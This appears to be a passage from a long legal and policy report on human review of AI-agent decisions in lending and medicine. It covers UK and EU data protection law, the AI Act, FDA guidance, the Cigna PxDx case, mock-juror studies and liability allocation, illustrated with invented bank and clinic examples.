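The UK had the same Article 22 until 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new articles don't apply to earlier decisions.

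The Act also defines a decision as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, gives five criteria for the person involved. The examples in the second column are invented.

| What the reviewer should do or have | How the bank's officer could fall short |
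| --- | --- |
| Assess the decision when the review can still affect the outcome | The letter goes out while the file is still in his queue |
| Be able to influence the outcome | His comments go into a log that nobody reads |
| Have the discretion and authority to change the decision | Only a manager can overturn a refusal |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | He doesn't know that the chain can mistake one-off receipts for income |
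| Take account of the data and factors behind the decision | He sees the ratio of 1.6 but not the bank statements |

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. The ICO adds that neither entering the data nor designing the system counts as involvement, since the design happens long before anyone decides a real case. In one of its examples that does pass, all the evidence that an employee is often late comes from an automated clock, but a manager reviews the records and decides to issue a warning.

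The guidance also rules out occasional spot checks because they leave some decisions unchecked. This affects any bank that narrows its approval triggers to save money. In the earlier lending example, the bank held 100 of 1,000 drafts and checked a random 5% of the other 900, or 45 files. The remaining 855 went out as automated decisions. The bank may still have good reasons to work this way, but it can't describe all 1,000 as human decisions just because an officer looked at some of them.

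In the UK, those 855 decisions can be lawful, but the bank must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for a person to intervene, and contest it. Inside Privacy quotes the ICO's description of the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards". The bank could also hold every refusal until an officer has reviewed it, as in the earlier table of triggers, since refused applicants have the most reason to complain.

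Health data are again an exception. The ICO lists three situations in which an organisation may base a significant automated decision on such data: the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it. The last two also need a reason of substantial public interest. If the clinic's physicians have too little time to read the conversations, the message about reflux may count as automated. The clinic couldn't fix that just by telling the man he can complain.

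The five criteria aren't settled law. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, with the final version due in the summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027. Organisations need the help, as the ICO's (2026) draft impact assessment for the guidance reports evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

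The regulator is also gathering evidence on agents specifically. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator expects approval thresholds proportionate to the risk of what an agent can do with personal data. It mentions human approval of high-risk actions as one emerging method, and suggests registering each agent with an owner, a set purpose and set permissions. An approval gate fits these expectations well, but the thresholds are mainly a security measure. An agent could stay within its permissions and still make an automated decision about a borrower.

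### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the supplier of a high-risk system and its deployer. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard a result, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, although awareness may not be enough, as the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests.

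Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a bank or hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system makes or helps make decisions about people in listed areas such as credit, the deployer must tell those people it is using the system.

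Neither article requires a person to approve every result. A supplier can choose oversight measures that suit the risk, which for many systems may mean monitoring with a power to intervene. The articles also don't set a minimum review time, but a bank that gives its officer two minutes for a fifteen-minute job will find it hard to argue that he has the necessary support.

In credit, the high-risk list covers systems that assess whether individuals are creditworthy or set their credit scores, but not systems for detecting financial fraud. Loans to limited companies fall outside the list, as they do outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work, but never a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate such things as their finances or reliability. A chain that assesses a sole trader's ability to repay is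 profiling the trader, so it remains high-risk even if it only drafts a recommendation for the officer to sign.

In medicine, the Act applies mostly through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale. This includes most software that helps diagnose disease. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

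Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and emergency triage, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties don't apply directly, so a clinic should check the current position before planning around the 2028 date. The GDPR already applies to both the bank and the clinic.

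### Whether a physician can check the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, the possibility of human review can determine whether software counts as a medical device at all. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions isn't a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or clinical guidelines.
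3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of the recommendations, so that the maker doesn't intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The guidance isn't binding, but makers use it to judge whether they need the agency's permission to sell a product. The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by giving the professional a plain-language account of the data and logic behind a recommendation and of its limits, including missing patient information. A well-designed evidence packet would contain much of this.

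Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave one answer instead of a list of options generally didn't qualify. In January 2026, the agency revised the guidance to say it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The clinic's draft wouldn't benefit from this change because more than one course of action is appropriate. The draft gives reflux as the only likely diagnosis, but the tightness on the stairs makes angina a serious possibility.

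Other arrangements fail earlier conditions. AI that drafts X-ray reports from the image doesn't meet the first, and an agent that told the man directly that he had reflux wouldn't meet the third, because he isn't a health professional. The FDA also doubts that a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation when the decision is urgent.

This test has an important weakness as a safeguard for patients. It covers what the maker intends and builds, but rubber-stamping depends on how the clinic organises the work. The maker could show every source passage beside the draft and qualify for the exemption, and the clinic could then give its physician 200 drafts a day. Software that fails the test can still be sold if its maker meets the device rules, which for a new diagnostic product usually means getting the FDA's permission first.

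### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA published examples of how firms use AI on 19 October 2026. According to the National Law Review, its examples of good practice include keeping human oversight meaningful and not treating it as "a box-ticking exercise". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the publication covers AI tools that staff use to support their decisions. A bank that uses such tools is therefore covered even if a loan officer signs every offer.

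Like the Financial Stability Board's non-binding guidance, the examples create no new requirements. But firms must still follow the FCA's existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires them to work towards good outcomes for retail customers. A firm wouldn't break a rule just by ignoring the examples, but it might have trouble explaining a bad outcome to its supervisor.

The case most relevant to approvers concerns firms that deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, and governance added later left gaps in accountability. The bank could have the same problem even with a good approval gate. If its officer finds insurance payouts counted as income in three files in one week, he can correct those three. But unless he can report the pattern to someone with the power to stop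 the chain, he will keep correcting the same mistake and eventually miss one.

In two of the good examples, people are involved at other points in the process. The Paypers describes a firm whose chatbot uses a regularly updated list of signs of vulnerability to identify customers who may need a human adviser. This check works like an approval trigger. Another firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI before deployment. The panel decides whether to use a system at all, so it can't replace review of individual loans.

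The FCA also warns that adding human review doesn't automatically reduce risk, and that manual checks can falsely reassure a firm while faults in the model remain, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Mondaq (2026) says firms that rely on a person to step in should consider whether they need to change the model or the way they use it. For the bank, this means fixing how the second agent calculates income as well as asking officers to watch for payouts. Data protection law gives the bank less reason to fix the calculation, because its test concerns how a person took part in a decision, and a careful officer's review can meet it even when the model is poor.

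### Cigna's reviews and California's law

The best-known dispute about nominal human review involves health insurance claims and software much simpler than an AI agent. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes PxDx, a system at the American insurer Cigna that compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for it. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files.

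Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the six minutes per review that the invented clinic allows, the same claims would have taken 30,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that sped up payments to physicians for routine, low-cost procedures, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the process kept patients from being treated, but patients may still have to pay for a test that the insurer refuses to cover. Few patients are likely to catch the insurer's mistakes. According to ProPublica, when Cigna added one test to the system, it estimated internally that only 5% of people would appeal.

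Customers sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They argue, among other things, that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director and that software made it instead. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of the legal claims and let others go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the customers' account is true and considers only whether it would support a legal claim, so the ruling didn't establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

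California already allowed only licensed professionals to deny or change care on the ground that it wasn't medically necessary. The state's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on that ground. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The tool must also use information about the individual patient, not only data about groups.

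The law covers reviews after treatment as well as before it, so Cigna's point about timing wouldn't exempt a similar process today. It doesn't set a minimum review time, but nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. Its main limit is that it applies only to state-regulated health plans and insurers, which leaves out many large employers' self-funded plans. It also doesn't govern how a clinic reaches its own diagnoses.

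The law also lets software approve a claim alone, but not refuse one. This protects the patient, since the insurer bears the loss from a wrong approval, and it takes fairly little of physicians' time. The same rule would work less well in the clinic, where the most dangerous answer could be an unreviewed message saying that nothing is seriously wrong.

### The same approver under three conditions

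Suppose an approver works under three arrangements. In the first, she has a few seconds per case but may refuse any result. In the second, she has plenty of time but must accept the result unless a manager, who doesn't look at the file, agrees to change it. In the third, she has enough time and full authority. She is a loan officer for the credit tests, a clinic's physician for the FDA's test, and an insurer's physician for California's. The answers are likely readings of each law, but a court could decide differently on the details of a case.

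| Test | No time | No authority to refuse | Adequate time and authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Probably automated, because she can't weigh the relevant data | Probably automated, because she can't change the decision | Probably human, if she really assesses each case |
| The UK's meaningful human involvement | Automated under the ICO's draft criteria | Automated under the ICO's draft criteria | Human, if she has the training and reviews every case before it takes effect |
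| Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, for credit from December 2027 | The bank probably fails to give her the necessary support | The bank fails to give her the necessary authority | Meets the staffing duty, if she is also competent and trained |
| The FDA's guidance | The software probably isn't exempt if its maker intends such quick decisions, but a rush caused by the clinic probably makes no difference | The software isn't exempt if its maker intends her to follow it, but a clinic's own rule probably makes no difference | The software may be exempt if it meets all four conditions |
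| The FCA's examples | Likely to count as box-ticking | Likely to count as box-ticking, with no real way to challenge a decision | Good practice, but the bank must still fix errors that recur |
| California's law | A denial is unlawful, because she hasn't considered the patient's history and circumstances | A denial is unlawful if the software's answer binds her | A denial is lawful if she is competent in the clinical issues and considers the required information |

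## Settling who answers when an approved decision is wrong

Suppose the clinic's physician approves the message about reflux, and ten days later the man has a heart attack that permanently damages his heart. Even if her approval counts as a human decision in law, that doesn't settle who should answer for the harm. The word "accountable" covers four separate questions:

1. Who caused the harm? The agent left the stairs out of its note, the clinic decided how many drafts the physician had to review, and she released the message.
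2. Who must explain it? The physician can say why she approved the draft, but perhaps only the developer can find out why the agent left out the stairs.
3. Who gets the blame? The man's family will probably think first of the doctor who signed.
4. Who pays? If the physician is an employee, it is usually the clinic or its insurer.

Her approval adds a cause without removing the earlier ones. It also gives the family someone to question, although she can explain only part of what happened. Its largest effect is probably to shift blame to her, because hers is the only name on the message. Whether it changes who pays depends on the law and the contracts.

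A fatal road accident shows how much judgments of responsibility can differ. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

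### The last person to touch the decision

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares a human operator with limited control to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A related term, "liability sink", refers to a clinician who becomes the target for damages claims over an AI system's mistakes.

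The physician at the clinic didn't choose the model, write its instructions or set the length of the queue. If the agent drafts 200 messages a day, gets 4% of them wrong, and she catches 60% of the errors, about three wrong messages go out in her name each day. She could be the clinic's most careful reviewer and still have the most mistakes on her record because she was given the most drafts.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. A requirement for human review can therefore make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, while shifting responsibility from the officials who chose it to the staff who use it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works,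 before relying on either.

The case for a named approver is that, without one, the patient may have nobody who must answer for a wrong decision. The developer can blame the clinic's settings while the clinic blames the developer's model. The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue in an October 2026 commentary that accountability will remain the clinician's role, however accurate AI becomes at diagnosis. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports their view that doctors who expect to be held responsible make choices differently from software that has no stake in the outcome.

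Parsons and Rodman focus mainly on what to do after the diagnosis. Patients often differ from the people in clinical trials, because they have several illnesses or want something different from treatment. Good care may then mean departing from the guideline, and somebody has to take responsibility for the risk. If the man with chest pain won't leave his wife alone to go to hospital, no test score can show which compromise is right for him.

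But on their account, the clinician owns the decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. A physician with two minutes per draft has the stake but not the time to reason. The family knows who approved the diagnosis, but she can't tell them why she ruled out angina, because she never considered it. Green's objection is therefore strongest against deployers who add an approver without giving them enough time or evidence, and much weaker against a well-run review.

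### What mock jurors think of a doctor who overrules AI

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and the rest can take years, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published one such experiment in NEJM AI in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 about one who missed lung cancer. Participants then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many sided with the patient or the family.

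| What participants learned about AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed the problem too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the problem, but half of its warnings are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists fared worst when they disagreed with an AI that was right. When the AI also missed the bleed, the result didn't differ significantly from the result without AI. A radiologist thinking only about a lawsuit is therefore safer agreeing with the AI, whether or not it is right.

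Knowing the AI's error rate made participants more lenient, though less so in the cancer case. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it can be wrong. A hospital that measures its AI's error rate could therefore use the figure to defend its doctors as well as to improve the system.

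The same group tested the order of the work in an experiment published in Nature Health in March 2026. In the hypothetical case, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating physician wants to give a drug that dissolves clots but could worsen a bleed, so the patient first has a brain scan. AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The drug worsens the bleeding, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage.

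Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read one of two versions of a case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from those counts, is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

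The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved. The second reading therefore seems to have removed the penalty for overruling the AI without giving the radiologist any extra protection.

The radiologist rejected the AI's warning in both versions of the case, which doesn't fit the suggestion in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. Participants may instead have thought that one reading wasn't enough after a warning. The experiment can't show whether the difference came from the extra reading or from the radiologist forming an opinion before seeing the AI's.

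The clinic's physician enters diagnoses before the draft opens, which is much like doing the first of two readings. But the doctor in the experiment overruled a correct AI, whereas the clinic's physician approved a wrong draft. According to AJMC, nobody yet knows whether reading twice reduces blame when the AI misses the problem.

Participants also answered online after reading a short description, without the expert witnesses and discussion they would have had in a real trial. They judged how careful the radiologist was, not how many errors a second reading would catch. A clinic might therefore look better in court without making its patients safer if it added a screen for a "first opinion" but gave radiologists no time to form one.

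### Blame for following AI and for rejecting it

Medical Protection, a non-profit organisation that protects doctors and other health professionals, thinks patients may accuse its members of negligence if they reject a correct AI recommendation, but that members may also become the "liability sink", held responsible for the error, if they follow a wrong one. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes the organisation's complaint that this happens even though clinicians have little control over how the system reaches its conclusions.

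The bind exists partly because a court considers the case after everyone knows which answer was right. The physician has to choose beforehand, perhaps knowing that half of the AI's warnings are false. If she follows every warning, one patient has unnecessary tests for each patient with a real problem. Baird points out in the Penn State release that this kind of caution causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises healthcare costs for everyone.

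There is evidence that following AI is usually the legally safer choice for physicians when it recommends standard care. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries consist of ordinary citizens.

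Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy dose harmed her. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table gives the average ratings.

| The doctor's decision | American public | German public | German physicians |
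| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Accepted advice to give a different dose | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Rejected advice to give a different dose | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups gave their lowest rating to a doctor who rejected AI advice to follow standard care. That doctor had gone against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it earned similar ratings, though the sample of physicians was small enough that they might still prefer acceptance by up to about two thirds of a point. The American results match those of an earlier study of 2,000 adults, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

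Every average is above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to find the decision defensible even though it had harmed the patient. The answers date from 2023 and 2024 and concern a single cancer case, so they are a weak guide to how a jury would treat an agent today.

An approver can find it hard to tell whether a draft follows standard care. Four weeks of an acid-suppressing drug may be a normal response to the symptoms in the agent's note. But a doctor who knew that the patient felt tightness when climbing stairs would normally check the heart first. A physician who reads only the note might think she is accepting standard advice, while an expert who later reads the whole conversation concludes that she departed from standard care.

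### What doctors' organisations want

In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% of physicians used AI at work, up from 38% in 2023 (*AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows*, 2026). Physicians ranked clear liability rules highest among the regulatory actions that would build trust in AI.

On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions, one of three steps in which it set out its position that autumn. The framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). These tests are useful for an approval step because the authority to sign satisfies only one of them.

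At the end of October, the association applied the idea in an issue brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the association argues physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the development and deployment is outside their control. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* divides responsibility similarly, but in more detail. Under this division, developers answer for the design, the data and their claims about performance. Health systems answer for choosing the tool, testing it locally and training staff. Clinicians answer for using it appropriately, checking its output in proportion to the risk and recording why they followed or overrode it.

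In November, the association called for laws to back this up. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the association wants to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Hospitals and others that require staff to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors it causes. AI companies would have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the policy would protect physicians who decline to use a tool or follow its recommendation.

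Protection this broad would remove the bind, but it could also reduce the incentive to review carefully. Who is protected depends largely on the words "as intended". A physician who clicks "approve" without opening the conversation hasn't used the agent as intended if the developer's instructions require reading it, and shouldn't be protected. The same physician might be protected if the instructions require only that a physician approve the message.

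The association represents doctors, so it wants others to bear more of the cost. Still, the insurance requirement would help patients, because a right to sue a small software company is worth little if the company can't pay.

Medical Protection also wants legal reform in the UK. It points out that courts there haven't applied producers' liability for defective products to software, and contrasts this gap with the changes in the EU. Phillips, who works at a firm of patent attorneys, is more cautious about putting all the blame on manufacturers. She argues that negligence law can divide responsibility between a hospital that deployed a tool badly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its effectiveness. Doctors may reasonably say they can't test a product, but somebody in the hospital's purchasing team should test it. She concedes that negligence law is not yet predictable in this area, because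 there is no body of decided cases on medical AI.

### Negligence and product liability in the UK

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, lawyers and technology specialists, published a legal statement titled *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It isn't binding, but courts and lawyers are likely to take it seriously because its authors include leading practitioners and a senior judge chairs the panel. The statement covers harm that nobody intended, and the panel concluded that existing law can deal with most such cases. An AI system isn't a legal person, so responsibility has to fall on the people and organisations around it.

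Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says the Bolam test remains the main test of negligence in medicine. A clinician isn't negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what he or she did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. A clinician who doesn't understand an AI tool, or doesn't properly oversee its output, will find that test harder to meet. Refusing to use an effective tool could also be negligent. The statement gives the example of a radiologist who, without good reason, doesn't use a system that is effective at finding tumours.

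An NHS trust, which runs public hospitals, has a duty of care to its patients that it can't delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. It is also liable for its employees' negligence. It may be able to recover some of the compensation from the developer later, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that dispute to end.

Patients are in the hardest position when the AI was wrong but the clinician reasonably relied on it. A claim against the clinician would then probably fail, and the patient might have to sue the developer. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless, but the Act may not cover software that isn't part of a physical product. It might cover an X-ray machine with built-in AI, but probably not the clinic's text-based agent. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform,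 plans to consult on changing this.

Without product liability, the patient has to show that the developer was negligent. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. The developer of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for harm it couldn't foresee, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* A company that turned such a model into a diagnostic agent would find it much harder to claim that it couldn't foresee a missed case of angina.

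Requiring approval can therefore help the developer, since an agent that can't send a message alone has less autonomy. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death claim in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A clinic that signs a similar licence may be accepting the developer's share of the risk, so it should read that clause closely.

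### The EU's new product liability directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, closes much of the gap that Medical Protection complains about. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

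A patient could still find it very difficult to prove that an AI agent was defective, so the directive lets courts order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. Courts can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

Under the directive, a manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the patient on the grounds that someone else contributed to the harm. If a defect in the agent and a careless physician both caused the heart damage, the man could claim the full amount from the developer. The developer might then try to recover part of it from the clinic. It could also argue that the agent wasn't defective, because a doctor was supposed to check every draft. How much protection a developer gets from requiring approval will depend largely on how courts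 respond to that argument.

Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that companies that embed AI in medical devices or patient apps count as manufacturers under the directive. A clinic could also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies an agent without the developer's involvement and puts the new version into use.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. The bakery's owner couldn't use it to claim compensation over a loan that the bank wrongly refused or should never have made.

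### Senior managers at UK financial firms

In UK finance, the firm answers to its customers and regulators even if an individual approver made the mistake. The firm holds the permission to do regulated business, and it keeps the responsibilities attached to that permission when it buys software or outsources work. The bakery's owner can complain about the loan to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which makes awards against firms, not their staff.

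A customer who relies on a general chatbot usually has no formal means of redress. Mills found that around 26% of UK adults trust tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, although few realise they would have no such recourse.

Some people at the firm also have personal duties. Under the Senior Managers Regime, regulators must approve the people who hold the most senior jobs, and each has a written statement of what he or she is responsible for. A regulator can fine or ban a senior manager under the "duty of responsibility" if it proves three things:

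1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened.
3. The manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop it.

The manager can be answerable for a wrong decision without having seen it. Suppose the bank's head of lending is a senior manager and receives a weekly report showing that an officer who can properly review 32 drafts a day is getting 240. If the bank's controls break the rules as a result, the head of lending will struggle to argue that having a person sign every loan was a reasonable step. The argument is much stronger if an officer missed an insurance payout even though the bank had hired enough officers, tested whether they caught errors and acted on the results.

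Senior managers who rely on a supplier's assurances may still be held responsible when a system fails, as a case from before AI agents shows. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety and soundness, also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank adequately managed its main IT supplier, including checking the supplier's assurances that it was ready. A senior manager who accepts a vendor's claim that its lending agent is 98% accurate, without testing the agent on the bank's own files, could be penalised on similar grounds.

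The loan officer has duties too, since most staff at these firms must act with due skill, care and diligence. His employer could discipline him for approving forty drafts without opening them, and in a serious case a regulator could act against him. But approving a loan doesn't make him responsible for the staffing or the choice of agent.

None of the firms that contributed to Mills's review wanted to change this model of accountability, though many were considering how to keep complying as they automate more. Mills agrees that the regime still applies. He warns that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside model providers and agents. A bank can reduce this problem by recording which senior manager answers for each agent before the agent handles its first case, and by updating the record when responsibilities change.

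### Who answers for the man's heart attack

This example is invented. A developer sold a clinic a diagnostic agent, with instructions that a physician must read the whole conversation whenever a patient mentions chest pain. One day the clinic gave its physician 200 drafts to review, which left 2.1 minutes for each. She approved a message about reflux after 95 seconds without opening the conversation.

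Under English law, the man would probably sue the clinic. He would have to show that the review fell below a reasonable standard, and the 95 seconds and the unopened conversation would be strong evidence that it did. The clinic would be responsible for its employee's mistake and for a queue that made proper review impossible. It could hardly argue that a responsible body of doctors would approve treatment for chest pain without reading what the patient said.

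He would also have to show that a proper review would probably have prevented the damage. He can probably show this if experts agree that same-day tests and treatment would have prevented it in 70% of similar patients. If the figure is 40%, his claim for the heart damage would normally fail, however careless the review was. It would also normally fail if the heart attack had happened five minutes after he received the message.

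Suppose he wins £400,000. The clinic or its insurer pays him, then tries to recover some of the money from the developer. It can do so if the contract allows it, or if the developer is also legally liable to the man for the same harm. In the second case, a court divides the cost fairly, based on each party's responsibility. If the developer's tests had shown that the agent's notes often left out pain on exertion, and it had told none of its customers, the court might make it pay £160,000. If the developer had warned the clinic and supplied a check that the clinic switched off, it might pay nothing.

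The table shows how other evidence could change the division of responsibility. The last column uses the American Medical Association's four tests.

| If the evidence shows that | More responsibility falls on | Because of its or her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the agent never asked whether exertion brought on the tightness | the developer | control over the agent's questions |
| the clinic had never tested the agent on patients with chest pain | the clinic | ability to prevent the harm |
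| the physician had reported similar omissions a month earlier | the clinic | knowledge of the risk |
| only a manager could reject a draft | the clinic | authority over the decision |
| the physician had six minutes, and the packet quoted the man's words about the stairs | the physician | ability to prevent the harm |
| she had entered angina as a danger she couldn't rule out, then approved the draft without giving a reason | the physician | knowledge of the risk |

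In the last two rows, blame would shift to the physician, but she wouldn't necessarily pay damages, because the clinic is still liable for its employee's negligence. Her professional regulator might still investigate, and her own record of considering angina could count against her. The same record would help her if she had rejected the draft and the clinic had sent it anyway. A deployer shouldn't respond by keeping fewer records, because without them the physician couldn't show that she had only two minutes, and the clinic couldn't show what the agent left out.

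Local testing matters because a tool can perform much worse at a new site than its buyers expect. Cognizant cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent test, it missed 67% of patients with the condition. A clinic that uses the tool despite such a result knows the risk, while one that never tests it misses a chance to prevent the harm.

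The four questions at the start would now have fairly clear answers. All three parties contributed to the harm. The physician should explain why she spent only 95 seconds on the draft, the clinic why her queue was so long, and the developer why the draft left out the stairs. The clinic, which also pays first, deserves most of the blame on these facts because it knew how many drafts it was giving her and could have changed the number.

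The clinic can settle some of this in its contract with the developer before it uses the agent. The contract should specify who pays for which kinds of error and require the developer to report known faults, help investigate serious cases, and keep old versions of the agent available. The developer may have replaced the model several times by the time the man's case reaches court, and Clyde & Co point out that causation may be difficult to prove if nobody can reproduce the output the AI would have given with proper use.

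Clyde & Co warn of "silent AI" exposure, where an insurance policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes losses from decisions that AI influenced. The clinic should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers a message that an agent drafted and a physician approved, and whether the answer changes if she didn't read the conversation.

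## Testing the approval step and deciding when to relax it

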